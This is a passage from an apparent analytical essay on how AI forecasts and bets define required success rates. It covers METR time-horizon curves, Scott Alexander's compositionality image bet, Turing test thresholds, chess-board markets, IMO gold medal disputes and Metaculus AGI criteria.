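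The pace of progress has changed since Ord made his calculations. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the period since 2019, but 130.8 days for models released since 2023. The table gives the delays at the original pace and at the faster one.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Delay at 212 days each | Delay at 131 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
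| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |

Above 99%, each extra nine in the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. That delays the forecast date by almost two years at the original pace and by 14 months at the faster one. METR calculated the 131-day doubling time from 50% horizons, so the last column assumes that growth in horizons at higher success rates has sped up just as much.

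### Testing the half-life model

Ord plotted his curve over METR's results for six agents. It fitted better than METR's logistic curve for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. He preferred his own curve because it has one adjustable number instead of two, but he ran no formal comparison and called the evidence merely suggestive.

A simple test is to predict each model's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the ones tdo posted.

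| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 50% horizon divided by its 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

Ord pointed out that the first prediction is within the margin of error. But all four predictions are too high, and by a growing factor, so the model is probably too optimistic about short tasks.

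People don't fit the constant-hazard model either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, but the actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours, so the mismatch is larger than he thought.) One possible explanation is that people are better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Another is that the data mix people of different ability. The people who still succeed on long tasks are mostly the strongest, so the group's success rate falls more slowly than any one person's.

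### A factor of 20 at 99%

Early in 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall as a task goes on. It has a second adjustable number, k, and

horizon at p = h × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls the further it gets. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this probably refuted his assumption of a constant hazard rate. He wrote that a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but he found it convincing that every model deviated in the same direction.

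If k is below 1, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first estimated and worse on short ones. Agents can reach very high success rates only on short tasks, so the horizons at those rates are shorter than he first estimated.

METR's logistic curve gives yet another answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for its original tasks, which means that halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. A 50% success rate is odds of 1 to 1. Reaching 80%, or 4 to 1, takes 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Reaching 99%, or 99 to 1, takes 7.7 halvings, so the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

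The next table applies all three curves to an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Delay from 50% to 99%, at 131 days per doubling | The same delay at 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 10 minutes | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Logistic, METR's average slope | 3.6 minutes | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 37 seconds | 3.6 years | 5.9 years |

With these typical values, the Weibull horizon is about a sixth of the logistic one. Ord reports a much bigger gap from Hamilton's analysis, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The size of the gap depends on the slopes of the two curves. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so choosing one curve over the other would move a 99% forecast by a year and a half at the faster pace and two and a half years at the slower one.

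The data don't yet show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better, while in METR's tests on held-out results the two did about equally well. The curves nearly agree around a 50% success rate but diverge at very high and very low rates, where METR has little data. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain" with either curve.

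METR also tried a logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, reasoning that people fail at trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time. It predicted hidden results about as well as the ordinary logistic curve. If such a ceiling exists, no task is short enough for a 99.9% success rate, however many times the 50% horizon doubles, unless the ceiling itself rises. The 99.5% figure is rough, but the possible ceiling is a good reason not to trust any formula's date for 99.9%.

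It is also unclear what a k below 1 means. Ord noted in his first essay that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the hazard rate averaged over all of them will appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. METR's tasks vary this way, since GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. A company that can identify the tasks an agent always solves may therefore get high reliability on them years before the average curve reaches that level.

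### Does high reliability follow the same trend?

All these delays rest on the assumption that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, so that the 99% horizon reaches a given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. METR expects roughly this, because its trends at 50% and 80% are similar. If high-reliability horizons grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year, and a forecaster who adds a fixed number of years will predict too early a date.

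Ord's analysis suggests a reason for parallel trends. If each new generation of models halves the hazard rate at every point in a task, horizons at all success rates double together. Hamilton's fits are consistent with this. In them, k hardly changed as models improved, and nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard rate throughout the task.

But the match between 212 and 213 days adds little evidence, since both horizons come from one fitted curve, and the two horizons don't grow at the same rate across the individual models in the table above. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, about a year apart, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. Ord was already puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon. He expected this to lower its k, but it didn't.

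Much of that widening may come from the way METR fits its curve. Failures on very easy tasks flattened Opus 4.6's curve, and errors in the recorded task lengths can flatten it too. METR's analyst estimated the effect of these errors by adding more of them, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero error. With this correction, four different curves put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at five to six times its 80% horizon, instead of ten times. The corrected ratio is about the same as METR found for earlier models. The analyst warned against relying much on the exact numbers, since the correction is very uncertain.

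The Princeton finding that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy suggests that the delay is growing, though it measures consistency and not horizons. Naam's comparison of two 80% horizons is evidence that progress on benchmarks overstates progress in everyday research. He extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's kind of task on September 1, 2026. This was 133 times the horizon he took from OpenAI's data on its own work, which would make the latter about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolation implied. Because both horizons use the same success rate but different kinds of work, the comparison doesn't show that reliability is falling behind. Showing that would require evidence that OpenAI's 50% horizon grew faster than its 80% horizon over the same months.

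For success rates up to 80%, it is still reasonable to assume a constant delay, though the true delay may be growing. For 99%, there is almost no direct evidence on whether the delay is constant or growing.

### What would settle it

Testers could settle much of this without measuring a 99% horizon. They could take a large, varied set of tasks of similar length on which today's best agent succeeds half the time, keep the tasks secret, and run each year's best agent on them. If 50% horizons keep doubling every 131 days and the trends are parallel, each curve implies a different failure rate on these tasks.

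| Time since the best agent succeeded 50% of the time | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, METR's average slope | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 2 years | 1.4% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

After two years, about 1,000 runs on different enough tasks would be enough to tell these predictions apart. If high reliability is falling behind, the failure rate would drop at first and then level off, even while the 50% horizon kept growing. The testers would have to read the remaining failures, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, the failure rate would level off even if the agent were still improving.

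### When the required rate is a human one

The required success rate can vary by task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the people who attempted METR's tasks, and measures the longest task at which a model is more reliable than those people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The essay concludes, with substantial uncertainty, that agents could match people at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

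The faster growth arises mostly because the human and agent curves have similar slopes, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, but more gradually than agents' do. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the agents' curves, the crossing point doubles about 3.6 times as often as the agents' 50% horizon, which is enough to explain the difference. The result is therefore very sensitive to the human curve, which is a weakness because METR paid people for speed and many of the human failures had little to do with ability.

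### Other kinds of work

The delays above come almost entirely from software tasks with automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it couldn't always measure how quickly success fell with task length. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, it assumed the average rate from software tasks (0.6), so the gap between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success is also an assumption for those benchmarks.

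Raising the required success rate delays the forecast date much more when the slope is low. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, because task length then predicts difficulty too poorly. In a field with a slope just above that cut-off, the 80% horizon would be about 1/50 of the 50% horizon, rather than a fifth. Even at 131 days per doubling, going from 50% to 80% would take two years instead of ten months, and going from 50% to 99% would take more than six and a half years.

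The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be wider for AI research than for METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of at least about two hours. If the 80% horizon is near the 12 minutes that Naam's comparison implies, the 50% horizon is around ten or more times as long, about twice the ratio METR usually finds. The two figures may not describe the same agents or the same month, however. Success also varied widely by type of work, as the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Agents might therefore meet an 80% requirement within months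 for one part of a researcher's job but take years for another.

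## The image-generation bet of 2022 to 2025

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that AI image generators would soon be able to draw what a complicated sentence describes. The terms stated how many images a model could make and how many had to be right, which works out to a surprisingly low required success rate.

Alexander and Vitor, a reader of his blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed about compositionality, here meaning the ability to put the parts of a description together correctly. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, then new, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt meant the fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. Vitor replied in the blog's comments that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

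Alexander first offered to bet that an AI would draw a single scene, a stained-glass woman in a library, sometime before 2025. That offer put no limit on attempts, so one lucky image in thousands could have won it. Vitor asked for three successes out of five similar prompts, and Alexander wrote the final terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give these five prompts, paraphrased here, to the best image generator they could get access to:

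- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

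The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern would judge.

### The success rate that the rule required

The rule applied the once-achieved reading to each prompt, with a limit of ten attempts. Suppose each image independently has a 10% chance of being right. By the at-least-once formula, the chance that a set of ten contains a correct image is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If q stands for that chance, the model passes three or more of the five prompts with probability

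10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

which is about 77%. If only the first image had counted, q would be 10% and the model would win less than 1% of the time.

| Success rate per image | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt | Chance of winning if only the first image counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |

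A model needed a success rate of only 6.7% per image to have an even chance of winning. It would have needed 50% if only the first image had counted, and 93.3% if all ten had needed to be right.

Requiring every detail to be right in the same image offset some of this leniency. Suppose a prompt has five details and a model gets each one right independently. To have an even chance of winning, it must get each detail right about 58% of the time. Counting only the first image would raise the required rate to 87%, and requiring all ten images to be right would raise it to 98.6%.

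Replying to a reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, even Alexander misstated the limit as five images per prompt. With five, a model that gets 10% of images right would have only a 33% chance of winning the bet.

### Victory declared and withdrawn

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. Alexander marked strictly at this point and gave it no credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. In September 2022, he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and farmer prompts. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer".

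Another Google model, PARTI, passed two prompts by Alexander's count and got a third right in its 11th image. It would have won if the limit had been eleven images instead of ten.

Many readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed with his marking. They couldn't see a bell on the llama's tail or anything that made the last robot a farmer. Some also thought the robots had made the task easier. A model that draws whatever is most plausible will tend to put a top hat on a man rather than a cat, but it is less likely to put one on a robot.

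Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of them rate the images. Surge AI reported that nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture and five accepted the best llama picture. The raven, fox and farmer prompts failed. Surge also asked raters to guess the prompts from the images. In the guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on a tail.

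The terms of the bet didn't specify how many people had to agree that an image was correct. Imagen passed one prompt if a majority was enough, two if an even split counted, and none if the raters had to be unanimous, so it lost by any of these standards. Alexander withdrew his claim, writing that most people saw one or two matches instead of three and adding "Sorry to Vitor and others." *Edwin Chen*, a page that collects passages from the blog, includes the retraction.

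### One prompt short

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports Surge AI's test of those two newer models on five prompts. Each model made ten images per prompt, and five raters judged them. Surge AI counted nine of DALL·E 3's ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images as correct, but none of its images for the other three prompts. None of Midjourney's 50 images was correct.

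DALL-E 3 came closest on the fox. In one image, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut instead of being held. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been.

DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right, or 22%. A model with a 22% chance on every image would have met the bet's conditions more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 didn't meet them because all its successes were on two prompts. Each prompt needed only one correct image, so eight of its nine correct cats made no difference. One correct image among the 30 for the raven, llama and fox would have been enough. Thirty failures are good evidence that its success rate on those prompts was below 10%. But if the rate was 2%, another 30 images would have had about a 45% chance of including a correct one.

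Alexander accepted the ruling. In Astral Codex Ten's *open thread 311*, he told readers that Chen had found the models "not quite there".

### From Imagen 3 to ChatGPT 4o

By December 2024, a model may already have been good enough to win the bet. Alexander scored a set of images from Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five. The llama finally had a bell on its tail, but the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. A reader who tried the prompts on the same model wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that it had "absolutely nailed" everything except the raven.

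Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited until June 1, 2025, the test date in the original terms. If he could have won as soon as any model passed, he could have tried every new release for three years.

On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* published the pictures that July, along with Gwern's opinion that Alexander had "clearly won the bet".

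| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022, marked by Alexander | The same images, marked by Surge's raters | DALL-E 3, January 2024, marked by Surge's raters | Imagen 3, December 2024, marked by Alexander | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025, accepted by Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | fail | fail | 0 of 10 images | fail | pass |
| Cat | pass | pass | 9 of 10 images | pass | pass |
| Llama | pass | evenly split | 0 of 10 images | pass | pass |
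| Fox | fail | fail | 0 of 10 images | fail | pass |
| Farmer | pass | fail | 2 of 10 images | pass | pass |
| Prompts passed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

### The markets on an early win

Forecasters had also predicted whether Alexander would win early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The page shows 85 forecasters and a community prediction of 90%, but the question resolved no. Alexander reports that prediction market users had given a 62% chance that Chen would rule in his favour that year, and that they were furious when Chen didn't.

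Naming Chen as judge did not settle how strict he would be, so forecasters had to predict his standards as well as the models' performance. They should have known from his 2022 ruling that he took "every particular" seriously. They also had to predict how evenly a model's successes would be spread across the prompts. A forecaster who correctly predicted DALL-E 3's 22% average but assumed it applied to every prompt would have been almost certain of a yes.

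### What people argued about

Most of the arguments were about the success condition. People disputed whether an orange ball was red, whether a plain background was a factory and whether a fox standing on an astronaut's hand was being held. The prompts were also ambiguous. Soon after the bet began, a reader asked whether an image would count if the man wore the top hat or the astronaut wore the lipstick, as the grammar allowed. The written terms didn't cover this, and Surge's raters mostly decided that the cat should be wearing the hat.

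Fewer people questioned the ten attempts, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, did. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) called the rule "stacking the deck", since no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. He also thought five prompts were far too few, and compared them with Winoground, a test with 1,600 items that checks whether models can tell apart captions containing the same words in a different order.

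Marcus also objected that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best result. This can matter as much as the number of images. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 32% chance of winning the bet, but with four such models and independent results, the chance that at least one wins is 79%. Real models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the true effect would be smaller.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would improve compositionality. He agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how confident to be after five examples.

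Vitor had the same doubt about the ten attempts. "By taking only the best sample, the AI's job is made too easy," he wrote in the comments on Marcus's essay. He had realised this shortly after making the bet but felt he couldn't pull out over it. His original request was about the number and variety of prompts. The ten images came from Alexander's draft, which copied the number that DALL-E 2 produced at a time, so a software default had a large effect on how hard the bet was to win.

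### Why the last result was easy to judge

Every earlier ruling had depended on one or two doubtful images, but by June 2025 the judge's decision no longer did. Gwern called the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, though some readers still thought it was orange. Another reader complained that the lines in the stained glass didn't join up as real leadwork would. If Gwern had rejected both pictures, Alexander would still have had the three he needed.

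The number of attempts no longer mattered either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Alexander needed one correct image out of ten for three of the five scenes, and got all five right on the first try. A model that was right 10% of the time would do that only once in 100,000 tests. Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right "by coincidence".

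4o clearly met the standard if "able to" means once, and its results are also consistent with stricter readings. Five successes in a row are just enough to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds more than half the time on prompts like these, but far too few to show that it succeeds 90% of the time, let alone 99%.

4o failed a harder prompt, in which Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under his arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, and with a key-carrying raven on his shoulder. 4o put the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. In the comments, one reader reported that the older model Flux had drawn this scene perfectly on the first try. Another said that Flux had just failed nearly all of the bet's easier prompts. Neither reported enough attempts to estimate a success rate.

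### The concession, and what the win proved

Vitor conceded, but complained on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had declared victory in 2022 without asking him and that he had never agreed to the robots. He thought his approach had been right but the examples "a bit too easy". He said he had underestimated progress, though "not by a lot", since he would have won a two-year bet. The January 2024 result supports that last claim, because the best model Surge tested then was still one prompt short. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had shifted the terms slightly and failed to consult Vitor, and apologised.

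In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a dog with five legs and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times running. He also suspected data contamination, because the five prompts had been public for three years and companies could have trained their models on them.

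Alexander replied that 4o did equally well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. A reader who had worried about contamination proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and found the picture "soundly convincing". Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. These are only a few more examples, but contamination seems an unlikely explanation for the win.

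The stage prompt is better evidence that 4o struggled with longer descriptions and strange bodies. However, Marcus stopped after four images, and the bet allowed ten. A model that got his scene right 10% of the time would fail four times in a row about 66% of the time.

Alexander and Marcus also meant different things by "able to". Alexander relied on successes and Marcus on failures, and a model that is right 90% of the time will produce plenty of both. Marcus uses "mastery" to mean something closer to "almost always achieved". He offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That bet would need a limit on the search for failures, because even a model with a 99% success rate will probably fail at least once in a few hundred prompts. Marcus's earlier search suggests one possible limit, since he found half a dozen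 failures in less than an hour.

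## How other forecasting questions have handled success rates

The image bet limited the number of attempts. Other questions about AI ability specify a success rate, require a single event or use a word such as "reliably", and a few depend on tests that nobody runs.

### Turing's 30%

In 1950, Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer by text and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of getting it right after five minutes. For the prediction to come true, a computer would have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time.

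*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that, with some prompts, GPT-4 convinced interrogators it was human at least 30% of the time, about two decades after the date in Turing's prediction. It never reached 50%, the more conventional pass mark, at which interrogators do no better than chance. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was human. When the same prompt told both models to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, one of the baselines, 21% of the time.

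Turing's prediction has come true, but 30% is an easy threshold to reach. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, scored 23% in the same experiment. Careless interrogators raise any system's score, because someone who guesses at random will pick the computer as the human half the time. If 60% of interrogators guessed and the rest were always right, the computer would score 30%.

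The 50% mark has a different problem, because testers usually conclude that a system has passed if they find no significant difference from 50%, and a small test can easily miss a real difference. If a system fools interrogators 35% of the time, a test with 20 interrogators has about a 75% chance of finding no significant difference from 50%.

Requiring a success rate of 90% or 99% would make little sense in a Turing test where participants pick which of two conversation partners is human, since a system that nobody could tell from a person would be picked only half the time. Participants picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

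### Nine chessboards out of ten

Image generators used to be bad at drawing chessboards, and people used two Manifold markets to bet on whether they would improve. *Will AI be able to generate correct images of a chess game*, which covered 2024, required a general-purpose model to draw the starting position correctly in at least 5 of 20 images. *Will an AI image generation model successfully generate a proper chess board*, which ran until July 31, 2025, required a correct board "9 out of 10 times using a single prompt".

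| Success rate per image | Chance of at least 5 correct in 20 | Chance of at least 9 correct in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | practically zero |
| 25% | 59% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A model that is right half the time would almost certainly meet the first requirement and fail the second. In the second market, one trader's best result with OpenAI's image generator was three correct boards out of four. If its true success rate was 75%, it had a 24% chance of passing a test of ten images. But the rules didn't limit the number of tests, and its chance of passing at least one of ten tests would have been 94%. A persistent trader could therefore have met the requirement with a model whose success rate was well below 90%.

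The longest argument in the comments was about the prompt. The market's creator had found one that produced ten perfect boards out of ten, but it included an image as well as text. Several traders objected that the model might just be modifying the picture. The creator agreed that only text prompts should count, and excluded Claude 3.7, which had drawn a board by writing code for a vector graphic. After these rulings, traders put the chance of a yes at 12%.

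### Missing fewer than 1% of violations

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) defines success in its forecast about chess's touch-move rule. An AI watching video of a game should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules. In cases that people find ambiguous, it should give reasonable justifications more than 90% of the time. Ren and Khoja gave this a 40% chance by the end of 2026.

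The 1% limit applies only to missed violations. A system that wrongly reported a violation on 1% of legal moves would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of all 80-move games. The comparison with a careful person should rule out such a system, but the evaluators would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

The 1% limit would also be hard to check. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of blatant violations, testers would need 299 violations on video, and the system would have to catch them all. Ren and Khoja instead ask for an open-ended search for misjudged games. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't measure a success rate because people will mostly report the failures.

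Other forecasts on their list vary in how precisely they define reliability. One gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027, AI agents will do software tasks that take people at least eight hours, "at a 50% success rate or higher", according to METR or another public evaluation. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 met that requirement within two months, although its confidence interval extended down to 5.3 hours. Another forecast is that AI will write persuasive legal briefs "without hallucinating any cases" by the end of 2027, but it doesn't specify how many briefs this must hold for. If 1% of a system's briefs cited an invented case, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

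### One gold medal

Questions about gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concern a single event, so they need no success rate. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, traders still argued about how many attempts a system could make. One hoped AI would get a single submission per problem, as students do. Another replied that a billion attempts would be fine for formal proofs, because all that matters is solving the problem, but that a system would get only one attempt for proofs in ordinary language, since nobody would read and grade ten.

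A third trader worried that a company could try many versions of its system until one qualified by luck. The market's creator answered that the whole collection would then count as the winning system, as long as it stayed within the time limit and nobody adjusted it after seeing the problems.

Paul Christiano's terms, posted on Manifold, banned companies from reporting the best of 100 full attempts but let the system itself choose among options within an attempt. It could write many candidate proofs and submit the one it rated highest, or divide its computing power among 100 approaches if an automated rule chose between them.

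It is reasonable to treat a system that chooses its own answer differently from one whose company picks the winning attempt after grading. A system that chooses its own answer has to recognise a good one, and when the company chooses instead, the system looks better at judging proofs than it is.

Google's winning model in July 2025 could explore and combine many possible solutions at once before giving a final answer, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI partly credited advances in "test-time compute scaling" (letting a model do more computation before it answers) in a statement that readers debated in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for the sixth problem.

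Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was unfair to compare AI models with Math Olympiad students. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, she wrote that the models often generate several solutions and select the best, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in the strongest answer. Epoch AI argued that the medals were mainly an achievement in reliability, because the models had produced five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission, even though no computer could check them automatically. Riehl's objection doesn't make the submitted proofs less reliable.

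Nobody outside the companies could check how the models had reached their answers. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's solutions but did not examine the system. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. The olympiad's president said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computation was used and whether humans were involved, or say whether the results were reproducible. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, quoted Terence Tao's warning against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" when competing teams choose their own test methods.

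The number of internal attempts does not seem to have changed how any of the medal markets resolved. It came up in the market on publicly accessible AI, which resolved no on July 29. A trader cited a paper that reported a gold-level result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model. The creator replied on Manifold that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The creator relied instead on tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates AI on mathematics competitions, in which no public model came close to gold. Those tests also allowed multiple attempts. According to Epoch, the model generated 32 candidate solutions to each problem and judged them itself in a knockout tournament, and MathArena repeated this process four times.

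The creator of that market did not think clever prompts would change the answer, because people who already know the solutions can steer a model toward them. The creator promised to pay everyone who bet yes twice what they would have won if someone found prompts that worked for 2025 and also won gold, or nearly won it, on the 2026 problems with the same models. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* prompted a similar argument over whether to count software researchers built around an older model after the contest. Traders gave that market a 6% chance of resolving yes.

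Requiring public access also moved the forecast date. In early 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. It later moved to July 2026, the month of the next olympiad.

### "Reliably" without a number

Metaculus' question about the first "weakly general" AI system is one of its most popular, with about 1,800 forecasters. A single system has to meet all four of the question's conditions.

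| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Turing test | "Able to reliably pass" a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots |
| Winograd schemas (sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret) | At least 90% correct |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test | A 75th-percentile score from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
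| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984 | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

The Turing test condition is the only one without a number. The SAT condition sets a score but not the number of times the system may take the exam. The Atari condition caps playing time, which limits how much a system can practise.

In March 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, shared a claim that only the Atari game remained of the question's conditions. As Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarised it, GPT-4.5 had passed a rough equivalent of the Turing test, GPT-3 had handled the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 had met the SAT condition. But the question requires a single model to meet all the conditions, and these are three different models. A newer model could probably do all three, but somebody would have to test it under the stated conditions.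 Traders on Manifold also pointed out that most language models have probably seen more than ten SAT exams in training, and that developers have little reason to leave them out.

GPT-4.5's result may not satisfy the Turing test condition either. Metaculus' administrators interpret the condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, whereas Jones and Bergen's participants had five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who knows how chatbots behave could ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon and identify many models by their polite refusals, which reflect how the models behave more than any lack of ability.

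It is also unclear what passing a Turing test "reliably" would mean, because even a perfect imitator could fail to do so depending on how the test is scored. Suppose a test has ten judges and a system passes if it fools at least five. A system that nobody can distinguish from a person has a 50% chance of fooling each judge, so it passes only 62% of the time. If it had to fool just three of the ten, in line with Turing's 30%, it would pass 95% of the time.

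Metaculus' question about a stronger, fully general system also uses "reliably" but explains it. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria, which require a system "able to reliably pass" a two-hour adversarial Turing test, though "a single demonstration" is enough if the test is well designed. The difficulty of the test makes up for the lack of repetition. One demonstration is also enough for the robotics condition, assembling a complicated model car. But the system must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, so the question uses different standards of reliability for different abilities.

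In mid-2026, both questions were still open on Metaculus, with median forecasts of September 3, 2027 for the weakly general system and November 8, 2030 for the stronger one. The Metaculus median for the weaker system was October 2025 when a Manifold user opened a market on that question. AI has improved a lot since then, yet the median has moved almost two years later. Forecasters may have been too optimistic about the Atari game, but they also have to predict whether anyone will run the required tests, which is a poor measure of AI progress.

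### Tests that nobody runs

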